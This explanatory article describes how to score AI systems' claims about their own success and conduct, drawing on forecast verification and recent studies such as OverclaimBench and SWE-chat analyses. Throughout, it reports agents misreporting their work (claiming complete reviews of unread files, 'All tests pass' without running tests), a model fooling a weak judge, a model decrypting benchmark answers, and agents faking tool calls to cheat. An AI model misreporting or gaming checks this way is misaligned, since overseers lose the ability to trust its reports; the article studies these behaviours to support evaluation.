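# Scoring AI systems' claims about their own safety and performance

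## What it means to score a system's claims about itself

A self-claim is a statement an AI system produces about itself. For example, a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands on its own to finish a programming task, may estimate how likely its work is to succeed or how often it would break a given rule. Scoring a self-claim means comparing it with the outcome, which is what the system actually did, and calculating the difference. Most of the methods come from meteorology, where forecasters have long assigned probabilities to rain and then checked them.

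*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case. A software engineer asks a coding agent to fix an error in a login service, and asks other agents built on the same model how likely the fix is to work. Their estimate is 72% before any code exists, 78% partway through and 92% once the change is complete. An agent told to look for bugs still gives 85%, although the change is wrong. The engineer now has to decide whether to merge the change, that is, to accept it into the code that everyone else uses.

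The engineer can learn little from the 92% alone, and a record of earlier claims would help much more. Kaddour and colleagues ran the same kind of assessment on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repairs that each touch about four files on average. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, since superseded, reviewed the finished changes and put the chance of success at 73% on average, but only 35% of the changes worked. Someone who had seen those results would probably send the 92% change to a human reviewer, or at least run more tests first.

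### Three kinds of self-claim

A forecast is a claim about something that has not happened yet, or whose result nobody has seen, such as "I will succeed with probability 0.8." The outcome is 1 for success or 0 for failure.

A report concerns something the system has already done, such as "I read every file." It usually comes without a probability, and a record of the session can show whether it is true. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) count an agent as overclaiming when its final message describes work that its transcript shows it did not do. They found this often. Their test does not depend on the agent's intentions, and it applies even when the finished work is correct.

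A bound or interval puts limits on a quantity, such as "I break this rule in at most 1% of sessions" or "this job will take between two and five hours." An evaluator can check the claim about hours by timing the job, but checking the claim about the rule requires watching many sessions to estimate how often the system breaks it.

Whether a claim is a forecast or a report depends more on whether the system could already have seen the result than on when it made the claim. The 92% estimate came after the agent had finished its work, but it was still a forecast because the tests that would decide the matter were not yet available to the agent. Kaddour and colleagues gave their assessing agents read-only access to the code so that the agents could not see the result early. In that study, the agent giving the estimate shared its underlying model with the agent that wrote the change, but it worked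 from a different prompt and saw different information. Whether that counts as a system judging itself depends partly on the definition of "self", and an evaluator should state which definition applies.

### Why one claim is hard to refute

*Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) opens with the question of whether a forecast of a 25% chance of rain was wrong if it rains. One day's weather is not enough to tell, since the forecast allows for rain. Similarly, if an agent claims that a change has a 92% chance of working and the change fails, anyone defending the agent can reply that this was one of the 8 failures in 100 that the claim allowed for.

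A hundred such claims are easier to test than one. If an agent states a 92% chance of success for each of 100 unrelated changes, about 92 of them should work. Bad luck could bring the count down to 88 or 87, but if the claims are right, fewer than one in a hundred such batches should have a count below 85. Bad luck could not plausibly explain a count of 35.

A few claims can be refuted by a single case. One unopened file refutes "I read every file," and one failure refutes a forecast of 100%. One failure also nearly refutes a forecast very close to certainty. If a system claims 99.9% and then fails, either a one-in-a-thousand accident happened or the number was wrong, and most people would suspect the latter.

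A short period of good behavior is weak evidence for a claimed limit on how often a rare event happens. A system that breaks a rule in 3% of sessions has about a one in five chance of getting through 50 sessions without a violation, so 50 clean sessions do little to support a claim that it breaks the rule in at most 1% of them.

The mix of cases in the set also matters. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a meteorological group that maintains a guide to checking forecasts, warns that pooling unlike cases can hide differences in performance. For example, an agent might claim too much on hard tasks and too little on easy ones, and the errors could cancel out in the average.

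### The basic terms

The base rate is how often the event happens across all the cases considered. In the study above, it was 35% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 22% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The base rate is also the simplest forecast, because someone who knows nothing about the individual tasks can predict 35% for GPT-5.2-Codex every time. Self-claims that score no better than this forecast provide no useful information about which tasks will succeed.

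An agent's claims are calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, it should succeed on about 80% of the occasions when it stated a probability close to 80%, and the same should hold at other levels. Calibration is a weaker property than it sounds. Foster and Vohra give the example of a place where it rains every second day. A forecaster who always states 50% is calibrated, and so is one who states 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days. A third, who states 90% on rainy days and 10% on dry days, is not calibrated, but those forecasts are more useful for planning a picnic than a constant 50%. Foster and Vohra also prove that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can be calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather, by randomizing forecasts in a suitable way.

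The constant 50% forecast lacks sharpness, which Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) define in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* as the concentration of the forecasts. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, while calibration also depends on the outcomes. Sharp forecasts of a yes-or-no event lie far from the base rate, and sharp forecasts of a quantity are narrow intervals. They recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration, and the condition is essential. Before starting work, Gemini 3 Pro estimated its chance of success at 99% on average, which is about as sharp as a forecast can be, but it succeeded on 22% of the tasks. Because nearly every estimate was at the top of the scale, the estimates also had little discrimination, meaning that they barely separated the tasks that would succeed from those that would fail.

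A scoring rule turns a forecast and its outcome into a single number. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Some rules reward exaggeration. Suppose an agent succeeds on 7 tasks out of 10 and cannot tell in advance which ones. If the penalty is the plain difference between probability and outcome, the agent's average penalty is 0.42 per task if it always states 70%, but only 0.30 if it always states 100%. Under the Brier score, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%, so the agent does better by stating its true success rate. A rule is proper if, like the Brier score, it gives no other number a better expected score than the forecaster's true estimate, and strictly proper if it gives every other number a worse one.

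Coverage is the share of stated intervals that contain the true value. It is the counterpart, for intervals, of calibration for probabilities. If an agent gives 20 intervals for how long its jobs will take, each at 90% confidence, about 18 should contain the actual time. If only 12 do, coverage is 60% and the intervals are too narrow. An agent can easily reach full coverage by giving very wide intervals, such as "between one minute and one year", so sharpness matters here too.

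### From rain to language models

Meteorologists had argued for more than fifty years about how to grade forecasts when Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed his score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He objected that grading schemes tempted forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system," since it was often easier to work out which forecast would earn a good grade than to predict the weather. He proposed asking for probabilities and penalizing the squared differences between them and the outcomes. He summed over every category, counting both rain and no rain, so his scale runs from 0 to 2, while the version now usual for yes-or-no events runs from 0 to 1.

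In Brier's worked example, it rained on 3 occasions out of 10. The forecasts scored 0.19, better than the 0.42 for stating the base rate of 30% every time. In a longer series of 85 forecasts, it rained only about half the time when the forecaster had put the chance at 80% or more, and Brier advised adjusting the probability scale. By then the Weather Bureau had used the score for several months on experimental six-hour forecasts. Brier attributed some of the early criticism to disillusionment at how seldom anyone could predict rain with much confidence.

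In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic applied these measures to language models' judgments of their own answers. They tested models of up to 52 billion parameters and asked for two probabilities. One, P(True), was the probability a model put on "true" when it was shown its own answer to a question and the options "true" and "false." Answers that the largest model rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. However, these probabilities were poorly calibrated unless the prompt included worked examples.

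P(IK), short for "the probability that I know," is a model's estimate, made before it proposes any particular answer, that it can answer a question correctly. The researchers had the model answer each trivia question 30 times, then trained it to predict the share of correct answers from the question alone. On new trivia questions the predictions were well calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.151 (lower is better). They carried over only partly to other tasks. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, the same predictor gave uniformly low probabilities and scored 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 earned by always predicting 50%. Training on several kinds of task, including LAMBADA, lowered that score to 0.108. P(IK) also responded to information in the prompt, rising from 18% to 78% on an obscure question about a state's rodeo hall of fame when the researchers supplied the relevant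 Wikipedia article.

Kadavath and colleagues recognized that such a number might only measure how hard a question is in general. To check, they trained two models of equal size on different text and compared them on trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Each model gave a higher average P(IK) to the questions it could answer, but the margin was only about 6 percentage points (0.463 against 0.409 on one set, 0.477 against 0.408 on the other). The number therefore contained some information about the particular model, but not much.

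These results come from 2022 models, nearly all of which lacked the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. The paper warned that such training disrupts calibration, although in a quick experiment a simple rescaling of the probabilities repaired much of the damage. It set aside the possibility that a model learns to deceive. The tasks were also small, such as answering a trivia question, doing a sum or writing a short program.

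Researchers have since moved to tasks with many steps. Kaddour and colleagues present their measure, "the probability that I succeed," as an extension of P(IK) to work that involves reading files, editing them and running commands. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small agent to state at every step its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed, and scored each one against the final result. After training, the agent's confidence at the first step already identified many of the tasks it would fail, but was much less informative about which of several attempts at the same task would succeed.

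Researchers have also begun to ask models about their conduct. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models how often they would give in to a user's pushback, misuse a tool or lie under pressure, and compared the answers with measured rates. Kadavath and colleagues had already counted accurate prediction of one's own behavior as part of self-knowledge, but their experiments dealt with knowing answers.

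### What a score can establish

Scoring can establish whether a system's claims were accurate over the cases tested, but not whether the system behaved well. An agent that forecasts a 30% chance of breaking a rule in each session, and does so in 30% of them, is unfit for use even though its forecasts are perfectly calibrated. An agent that gives itself a 50% chance of success before every task and always succeeds gets a poor score despite doing excellent work.

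A system's performance and the accuracy of its claims about itself can even move in opposite directions during training. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a model to write a "confession" after its main answer, stating whether it followed its instructions. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting a failure carries no penalty. In one experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge for both outputs. The model learned to fool the judge in its main answers, for instance by labeling sentences with false word counts, so the answers' apparent accuracy rose while their true accuracy fell. Its confessions became more accurate under the same judge, until they admitted nearly all of the failures. An evaluator who scored only the confessions would have missed the decline in the main answers.

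A forecast can also be accurate without being useful. The working group on forecast verification gives the example of predicting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is nearly always right but doesn't help anyone make a decision. A coding agent's 99% confidence in its spelling corrections, even if justified, is similarly of little use. And even if the 92% figure for the engineer's change is calibrated, it doesn't measure how much damage a failure would do, so she has to judge that from what the login service protects.

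A score also covers only what the evaluator asked about. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that, under their own method at OpenAI, a model may answer every question honestly and still leave out a fault that nobody thought to ask about. For example, an agent could accurately report which files it had read in every session without disclosing that it was also rewriting the tests.

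## Wording the claim so that it can be checked

Before asking a system for a claim, an evaluator has to specify the event the claim is about, the situations it covers, the number and length of trials, the form of the answer, and who decides whether the event occurred. All of this should be written down before anyone sees an outcome. Otherwise the evaluator can choose the interpretation that suits the result, often without noticing.

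### From a remark to a scorable claim

Suppose a coding agent says, "I rarely delete files without asking." Deleting could include overwriting a file or clearing temporary files the agent made itself. Asking could mean getting the user's approval, or posting a question and carrying on. The evaluator might count a command as deleting without asking if it removes or overwrites a file that existed before the session and the user has not approved this during the session.

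Definitions based on logged actions are the easiest to apply. Blandfort and Pawar used one to test an airline booking agent. Every simulated customer demanded something the airline's policy forbade, so any command that changed a booking counted as a violation, and handing the customer to a human did not. A script could count the violations without anyone interpreting the agent's messages.

Next, the claim should specify the situations it covers, because the rate depends on how often the agent has a reason to delete anything. An agent that mostly answers questions about code will have a nearly clean record whatever its habits. In the airline test, by contrast, customers kept pushing after a refusal, so the resulting rate is a poor guide to how an agent behaves with ordinary customers. For the coding agent, the evaluator could draw sessions at random from last month's requests to clean up a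 code repository.

The result can depend heavily on what the evaluator counts. If the agent deletes ten files in every session and one lacks approval, the violation rate is 10% when counted by deletion but 100% when counted by session. Here the evaluator counts sessions, runs 200 of them, and ends each one when the agent reports it has finished or after 40 steps. Without a cutoff, long sessions would give the agent more chances to break the rule. The plan should also specify the model version and settings, since switching a model's reasoning on or off can change its behavior.

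"Rarely" then has to become a number. A whole percentage can't express a rate between zero and 1%, so a count out of 200 works better for rare events. The plan also needs a rule for refusals. Blandfort and Pawar found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused one kind of question outright with reasoning off but answered it with reasoning on. A script can flag the removals, and someone who has not seen the agent's answer can check each flagged session for approval.

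The question now reads: "In how many of 200 clean-up sessions, each lasting at most 40 steps, will you remove or overwrite at least one existing file without the user's approval in that session?" If the agent answers 4, it has claimed a rate of 2%, and the evaluator can check that claim by running the sessions and counting.

### Forms of question

The same behavior can be the subject of several kinds of question, and each needs a different outcome to check it.

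| Form | Question to the agent | Outcome needed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct rate | In how many of these 200 sessions will you delete a file without approval? | The count over the 200 sessions |
| Choice between two situations | Are you more likely to do this when the disk is full or when the user is in a hurry? | The measured rate in each situation |
| Single case | Here is one request in full. How likely are you to do this? | What the agent does with that request |
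| Interval | Between which two numbers will the count fall, with 90% confidence? | Whether the count falls between them |

Blandfort and Pawar tried the first three forms on nine behavioral tests. Each test covered a range of conditions, such as different academic subjects in which a user disputes a correct answer. The researchers correlated predicted with measured rates across the conditions. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions tracked the measured rates perfectly, and 0 would mean no relationship. The average correlation was 0.04 for direct rates, 0.22 for choices between two situations and 0.24 for single cases.

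Besides its form, the single-case question had the advantage of including the exact test material instead of a general description. When the researchers added that material to the choice between situations, the correlation for that choice stayed at 0.22. Choosing between situations therefore seems to help mainly when the description is general. One possible explanation, according to the researchers, is that the model does not have to give an incriminating number about itself.

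However, a choice between situations does not give a rate, so it cannot test a claimed rate of 2%. An agent could be right that it deletes more files for hurried users but badly wrong about how many. The other two forms can test such a claim. Directly stated rates averaged 19 percentage points below the measured rates, and single-case predictions averaged 9 points below. Single-case predictions are also limited in long tasks, because the model sees only the opening situation and has to guess how the rest will unfold.

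An interval shows how sure the system is of the rate, which the other forms do not. "Between 2 and 9 sessions" and "between 0 and 60 sessions" could both come from an agent whose best guess is 4. The question must state the confidence level, because that determines how often a miss is acceptable. The scoring must penalize wide intervals as well as misses.

Wording also matters within each form. Questions that begin "In how many would you…" tend to draw a statement of policy ("I would not") instead of an estimate of frequency. In one of Blandfort and Pawar's comparisons, 72% of the answers to such questions were exactly zero, compared with 49% when the same questions were about a typical capable AI assistant.

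A precise definition can push a model's stated rate toward zero. One test offered extra points for an answer that the model believed to be wrong. When the question spelled this out, a Gemini model's average stated rate fell from 75% to 0%, and a DeepSeek model's from 44% to 8%. The question should still include the definition, because an agent that doesn't know that overwriting counts as deletion hasn't made a forecast about overwriting. Prompts that discouraged zeros produced more admissions, but the answers then tracked behavior less well, so it is probably better to accept a zero and score it.

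### Asking the same question several times

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different numbers. Asking it several times in fresh conversations shows how much the answer varies by chance. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models five times per patient for the probability that the patient had a given condition. The standard deviation of the repeated answers averaged about 10 percentage points and ranged from 4 to 17 depending on the model and disease. A gap of 5 points between two single answers is therefore usually weak evidence of a real difference.

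A model can repeat a bad estimate very consistently. Blandfort and Pawar divided repeated predictions into two halves and found correlations of 0.8 to 0.95 between the halves, although the direct rates barely tracked behavior. They had asked at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness and probably raised the agreement. Repeating a question measures how much the answers vary. Five matching answers from one model are not five independent pieces of evidence, and the spread among them is no substitute for an interval.

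The evaluator should decide which number to score, such as the median of five answers, before the outcome is known. Choosing among the five afterward would make almost any system look better than it is.

### Matching the question to the behavior

Psychologists have long known that personality questionnaires, an easy way to ask a system about itself, predict particular actions poorly. In humans, correlations between broad traits and specific behavior rarely exceed 0.20. Stated intentions to perform a specific act correlate with behavior at about 0.47. Questions about such intentions specify a target, an action, a context and a time, much as the clean-up question does.

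Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, compared the two approaches on 11 language models. The broad questionnaire covered the "Big Five" personality traits, such as agreeableness, with items like "I see myself as someone who is talkative." The specific one asked, for example, whether the model intended to follow a loss-averse strategy over the next 20 rounds of a card game. The models then did four tasks:

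- choosing how many cards to turn over in a game where a bad card wipes out the round's winnings;
- answering moral dilemmas, then answering again after someone disagreed (a test of sycophancy, or giving in to a user's opinion);
- stating confidence in answers to factual questions, then restating it on review (a test of honesty);
- sorting words in a test of implicit bias.

The researchers tested each model under 27 combinations of temperature, random seed and system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). They asked the specific questions in two opposite versions, such as loss-averse and gain-seeking, which gave 54 observations per model and task. They then correlated answers with behavior within each model.

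When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, answers to the specific questions correlated with behavior at 0.67 for honesty, 0.47 for sycophancy and 0.22 for the card game. The best correlations for the Big Five on these tasks were 0.06 or 0.07. For implicit bias, the correlation with the specific questions was −0.59, so a stronger stated intention to sort without bias went with more bias.

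With the task in a separate conversation, most of the correlation between the models' answers and their behavior remained for honesty (0.53), but it fell to −0.07 for sycophancy and 0.12 for the card game. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B still had a clearly positive correlation over all the tasks. The models' answers about sycophancy were fairly similar in the two arrangements (a correlation of 0.59), but their behavior in one was unrelated to their behavior in the other (−0.02), so seeing the questions first had changed what they did. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore recommend asking and testing in separate sessions when the aim is to predict behavior in deployment.

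The study's evidence for specific questions is weaker than its same-conversation results suggest. Asking about a loss-averse strategy can prompt a model to play that way, while asking about being talkative does not. Without that influence, answers to the specific questions had a strong positive correlation with behavior only on honesty. The answers were also ratings from 1 to 7, so the study could test whether they rose and fell with behavior, but not whether a stated rate was right.

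Other work suggests that choosing a concrete trait is not enough. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), self-ratings on a questionnaire designed for language models had an average correlation of only 0.09 with human ratings of the models' behavior. Even self-rated wordiness did not predict how many words a model wrote (correlation 0.12). *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared how strongly models agreed with statements of preference to the choices they made in matching situations. The relationship was inconsistent, and for several traits stronger agreement was associated with less of the behavior.

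### Does the system act on the number?

A model might state a probability of 80% without using anything like that number when it decides what to do. Yamin and colleagues devised a way to check this using only the model's answers. They tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks, covering heart disease, diabetes, fever and colic. For 200 cases per task, they asked the model in one conversation for the probability of the condition, and in another to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. They kept the conversations separate so that the stated number couldn't influence the decision.

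If a model's stated probability captures all the information it has about a patient, its decision should add none. Among patients to whom the model gave a 30% chance of heart disease, if those it diagnosed as ill were ill more often than those it cleared, its decisions used information that the 30% left out. Formally, the condition is a ⊥ θ | p, meaning that the action a is independent of the patient's true state θ given the stated probability p.

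The second condition is that as the stated probability of illness rises, the model should shift toward actions that are worth relatively more if the patient is ill. The researchers searched for any set of values for the actions that would make the model's choices fit this pattern, and counted a failure only if none did, so they did not have to assume how much the model valued each action. They also proved that data could have come from a roughly rational decision-maker who believed the stated probabilities if and only if the data meet both conditions.

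All 16 combinations of model setting and task failed the first test. The researchers predicted each patient's true condition from the stated probability alone, then from the probability and the model's decision together. Including the decision reduced the squared error by 5% to 6% on average for DeepSeek and the two GPT-5 settings, and by 15% for Llama. Rescaling the probabilities to improve their calibration did not remove the failures. On the second test, nine combinations clearly passed, six were compatible with a weaker version of the condition, and one, Llama on fever, failed. For the stronger models, the stated probability was an incomplete but fairly good guide to what they acted on.

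Passing both tests would not prove that a model believes the number it gives, and the paper notes that a sufficiently sophisticated system could pass while deliberately misreporting. The tests concerned patients, but the method would also work for models' claims about themselves. An evaluator could ask a coding agent for its chance of finishing each task and, in a separate conversation, whether it would take the task or hand it to a person. The agent would then attempt every task, including those it said it would hand over. If it failed those more often than other tasks with the same stated chance, its choices would help predict failure beyond what its stated chances already showed.

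Yamin and colleagues also tested whether naming the scoring rule in the prompt changes a model's answers. One version told the model that it would be scored by squared error, as in the Brier score. GPT-5's and DeepSeek's answers moved by 7 to 11 percentage points, about as much as they varied when the researchers repeated the original question. Llama's moved by 22 points, more than twice its usual variation. These figures don't measure whether the answers became more accurate. The sentence about scoring also had no consequences for the model, so it tests the effect of wording more than that of an incentive. An evaluator should decide in advance whether to include such a sentence and use the same version throughout.

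### How wording goes wrong

When the wording of a claim leaves a situation undefined, two people usually reach different totals from the same logs, or nobody can say whether a particular session belongs in the set. Trying the wording on a dozen old sessions will reveal most of these problems before they affect a real score.

A misunderstanding is harder to notice when the system's answers refer to different situations from the ones in the test. To check for this, Blandfort and Pawar had another model write new scenarios from the same general descriptions and measured behavior in those too. On the airline test, the models' answers fitted the original cases better than the new ones (0.47 against −0.14), so a misunderstanding could not explain the errors. On a test of demographic bias, the answers fitted the new scenarios better (0.53 against 0.35), so the description may have caused some of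 the errors.

Some claims are compatible with every outcome. "I may delete a file when the situation calls for it" fits both an agent that never deletes a file and one that deletes a file in every session. An evaluator can catch such a claim by trying to write down, before the test, a result that would contradict it. Exceptions such as "unless it was clearly necessary" cause the same problem if someone decides what was necessary only after reading the logs.

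Revising the question after seeing results makes a system's claims look more accurate than they are. Blandfort and Pawar calculated that choosing in hindsight whether each direct question should include a sentence asking for an honest answer would have raised the correlation by 0.07 on average and by 0.28 in one case, which is a lot when the correlations are close to zero. The signs of such revision are a missing dated copy of the question, a published wording that differs from the one first used, or accuracy that drops on new cases. To guard against it, Blandfort and Pawar chose their wordings on one set of cases, wrote down thirteen expected results, and then scored a second set once. Nine of the expectations held, one held in part, and they reported the three that failed.

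## Finding out what the system did

After settling the wording of a claim, an evaluator has to establish what the system did without relying on the system's own account. The four main sources of evidence are hidden tests, action logs, human reviewers, and other models acting as judges. They are listed roughly from strongest to weakest, because each depends more on judgment than the one before it. Even a strong source can be unsuitable for a particular claim.

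### Matching the source to the claim

A hidden test is a check that the system can't see or alter while it works, such as automated tests that the evaluator runs on a finished code change. It gives the same result whoever runs it, and it suits forecasts of success. If an agent gives its fix a 92% chance of working, the tests determine whether the outcome is 1 or 0, at least for the faults they cover. However, a system can sometimes find the hidden answers. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model recognized a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers. A success obtained that way doesn't support a forecast about searching the web.

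Hidden tests are a poor check on reports of past work, because an agent can truthfully report that two trial cases passed and then fail on new ones. *AgentSWE* (2026), a study in which coding agents built other agents, compared each builder's final report with the record of its work, and did not count failures on hidden cases against reports about tests run during development. The record contradicted nine reports, all from builders that claimed completion, and none of the 21 in which builders admitted failure or partial completion. In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program gave the required output on both trial cases, but the final file differed from every version it had run.

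The natural way to check a claim like that one is against an action log, which the software around an agent records as the agent works. Evaluators can also use logs to check whether an agent followed rules about its actions, such as a ban on deleting files without approval. Logs are strong evidence only if the agent can't tamper with them. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, into agents that had hacked the company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

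Logs are less useful for checking claims about results. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) describes an agent that reported "All tests pass" after running commands that only searched through the test files. The log shows that the agent had no basis for the claim, but not whether the tests would have passed. A result in the log can also be for something other than what the agent reported on. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a report that a fix was "deployed and healthy" when the healthy result in the log was for an older version of the software.

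Human reviewers can judge claims that need interpretation, such as whether "done" covers everything the user asked for or whether an agent has correctly explained a fault. But they cannot always reach a verdict. Of the 395 disputed claims that Yang and colleagues examined, 56 remained unresolved because the surviving records were inconclusive. Such cases are best recorded separately, since counting them as either true or false would bias the score.

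Reviewers can also be too quick to trust an agent's explanation. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes skimming runs that automated graders had marked as cheating and at first suspecting that the graders were faulty. Claude Fable 5.2 had described its solutions using numbers that differed slightly but importantly from those in its code. A reviewer should therefore look at the log and the files before reading the agent's explanation.

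A model used as a judge is the weakest of the four sources, but it can read thousands of sessions. It works best when the evaluator has already established the facts and the model only has to classify what the agent wrote about them.

### OverclaimBench

OverclaimBench, which Smyth and colleagues published in September 2026, uses a script to determine from the log which files an agent read. A model judge then classifies the agent's account of what it read.

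The benchmark has five tasks: a security audit of a billing service, a review of an infrastructure configuration, a decision on whether to release a payments service, a check of mathematical proofs, and a plan drawn from a software team's backlog. Each task has 100 to 519 files, in which the researchers planted one to four defects. Every proprietary model in the study could fit all the files for any task into its context window, the amount of text a model can work with at once, so length alone can't explain why those models left files unread.

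Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, which left 1,140 runs. The eight proprietary models ran in their makers' command-line programs, and the four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. The prompts did not encourage cheating and asked each agent to report how it had scoped its review.

The script looked for lines that occur in only one file. If one such line reached the agent, the file counted as read. This rule is generous, because a keyword search that returns a single unique line is enough. In 17.8% of the runs where every file counted as read, the agent saw less than half of the unique lines. If the agent had missed any file, the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, received the agent's final message and saved report, along with the script's findings. It decided whether the agent had admitted the gap, failed to mention it, or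 falsely claimed a complete review.

Agents missed at least one file in 774 runs (67.9%). They admitted the gap in 152 of those runs, did not mention it in 213, and claimed a complete review in 409. Smyth and colleagues call the last two groups misleading, and together they make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs. That share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only 1 of the 240 proofs but reported reading all of them in full. In another, GPT-5.6-terra accurately reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" but did not mention that it had never opened 85 of them. Counting such omissions can change how models compare. Grok-4.6 explicitly claimed a complete review in only 10% of its incomplete runs, the lowest share of the twelve models, but it did not mention the gap in another 66%. When both false claims and omissions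 count, four models do better than Grok-4.6.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, while agents that had read something from every file missed 32.4%. The difference probably comes mostly from the unread text, since agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had fully read and only 1.8% of the others. Agents that admitted gaps missed even more defects (76.8%), but a relatively large share of the admissions came from the proof review, where defects were harder to find. A user who read such an admission would at least know that the review was incomplete.

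In a further 1,200 runs, the researchers either required or prohibited subagents, which are additional agents that take on part of the work. Subagents reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600, but 93.8% of the incomplete reviews were misleading with subagents, compared with 80.7% without. Overall, the number of misleading reviews fell from 276 to 183.

These rates apply to long, demanding reviews. Smyth and colleagues made the file collections large and spread the evidence across them partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce overclaiming. They refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or its maker.

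### Reports from real use

Three studies of real sessions give very different impressions of how often agents misreport their work. All three draw on SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions from developers who agreed to have their coding agents' work logged.

Yang and colleagues sampled sessions at random, took one work report from each, and compared each report's claims with the earlier conversation and tool records. One author labeled the reports and another verified the labels. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.2%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence, and 57 contained three or more. A missing test alone was not enough to label a claim unfaithful.

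They also classified 339 claims that users challenged and agents then corrected or admitted were wrong. About 69% overstated what the work had achieved, often after the agent had made real progress. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done." It had pushed to the wrong repository, an error the tests could not have revealed, so the pull request (the proposed change awaiting review) was unchanged.

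In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) used a model to judge 8,600 sessions, some from SWE-chat and the rest from the research organization Transluce's own use of coding agents. The model flagged severe overselling of success in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's. Behavior counted as severe if it was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent or had significant consequences.

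Across 5,851 agent sessions, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the agents' final reports mentioned about one action in eleven. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims, so most of the omissions are to be expected in a summary. But the more an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the log. An evaluator with time to check only some reports might start with sessions in which the agent departed from its plan.

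| Source | What counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | False claim of a complete review, or silence about unread files | Incomplete reviews | 80.4% |
| Smyth and colleagues | The same | All reviews | 54.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | At least one false or unsupported claim | Sampled work reports | 37.2% |
| Zhang | Severe overselling | SWE-chat sessions | 1.8% |
| Zhang | Severe overselling | Transluce's own sessions | 0.1% |

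The threshold probably explains most of the difference between 37.2% and 1.8%. A wrong count of unfinished tasks makes a report unfaithful under Yang and colleagues' definition, but it would rarely be severe under Zhang's. Zhang also refined the judge to avoid false alarms in severe cases, which may have made it miss some real ones. The gap between the two collections in that study needs another explanation, such as different users, tasks or models. OverclaimBench's rates are higher partly because its tasks tempt agents to stop early and partly because it counts silence.

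An agent that claimed to misreport its work in at most 5% of SWE-chat sessions would therefore look accurate under one definition of misreporting and badly wrong under another. None of the rates measures how often agents misreport in general, and evaluators should score a claim against an outcome that uses the same definition.

Omissions need particular care because there is no false statement to find. In a test, the evaluator can create an obstacle in advance, such as by removing a file the task needs, and check whether the system's report mentions it. In a real session, someone first has to find the obstacle in the log.

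### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

Suppose an agent claims to break a rule in 1% of sessions, and the claim is correct. A model judge catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of clean sessions. Among 10,000 sessions, 100 contain a violation and 9,900 are clean. The judge flags 90 of the sessions with violations and 198 of the clean ones, for a total of 288. The measured rate is therefore 2.9%, and the agent's correct claim appears to understate the true rate by almost two-thirds.

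An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can undo the distortion. If r is the true violation rate, s the share of violations the judge catches, and f the share of clean sessions it wrongly flags, then the measured rate m is

m = s × r + f × (1 − r).

Solving for the true rate gives

r = (m − f) / (s − f) = (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.01.

The corrected rate is only as accurate as the estimates of s and f. If the evaluator estimated that the judge wrongly flags 1.5% of clean sessions instead of 2%, the corrected rate would be 1.6%. An estimate of 2.5% would give 0.4%, and 3% would give an impossible negative rate. Checking the judge on 200 clean sessions would not be enough to estimate f precisely. The judge should wrongly flag about 4 of them, but anything from 1 to 8 would be unsurprising, so the estimate of f could easily fall between 0.5% and 4%.

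When violations are rare, it is usually better to have people check every session the judge flags. In the example, they would read 288 sessions and confirm 90 violations. Dividing 90 by the judge's 90% catch rate gives 100, the true number. The catch rate is hard to estimate from the unflagged sessions, because only 10 of those 9,712 contain violations. The evaluator can instead plant known violations in copies of clean logs and measure the share the judge finds, provided the planted cases resemble real ones.

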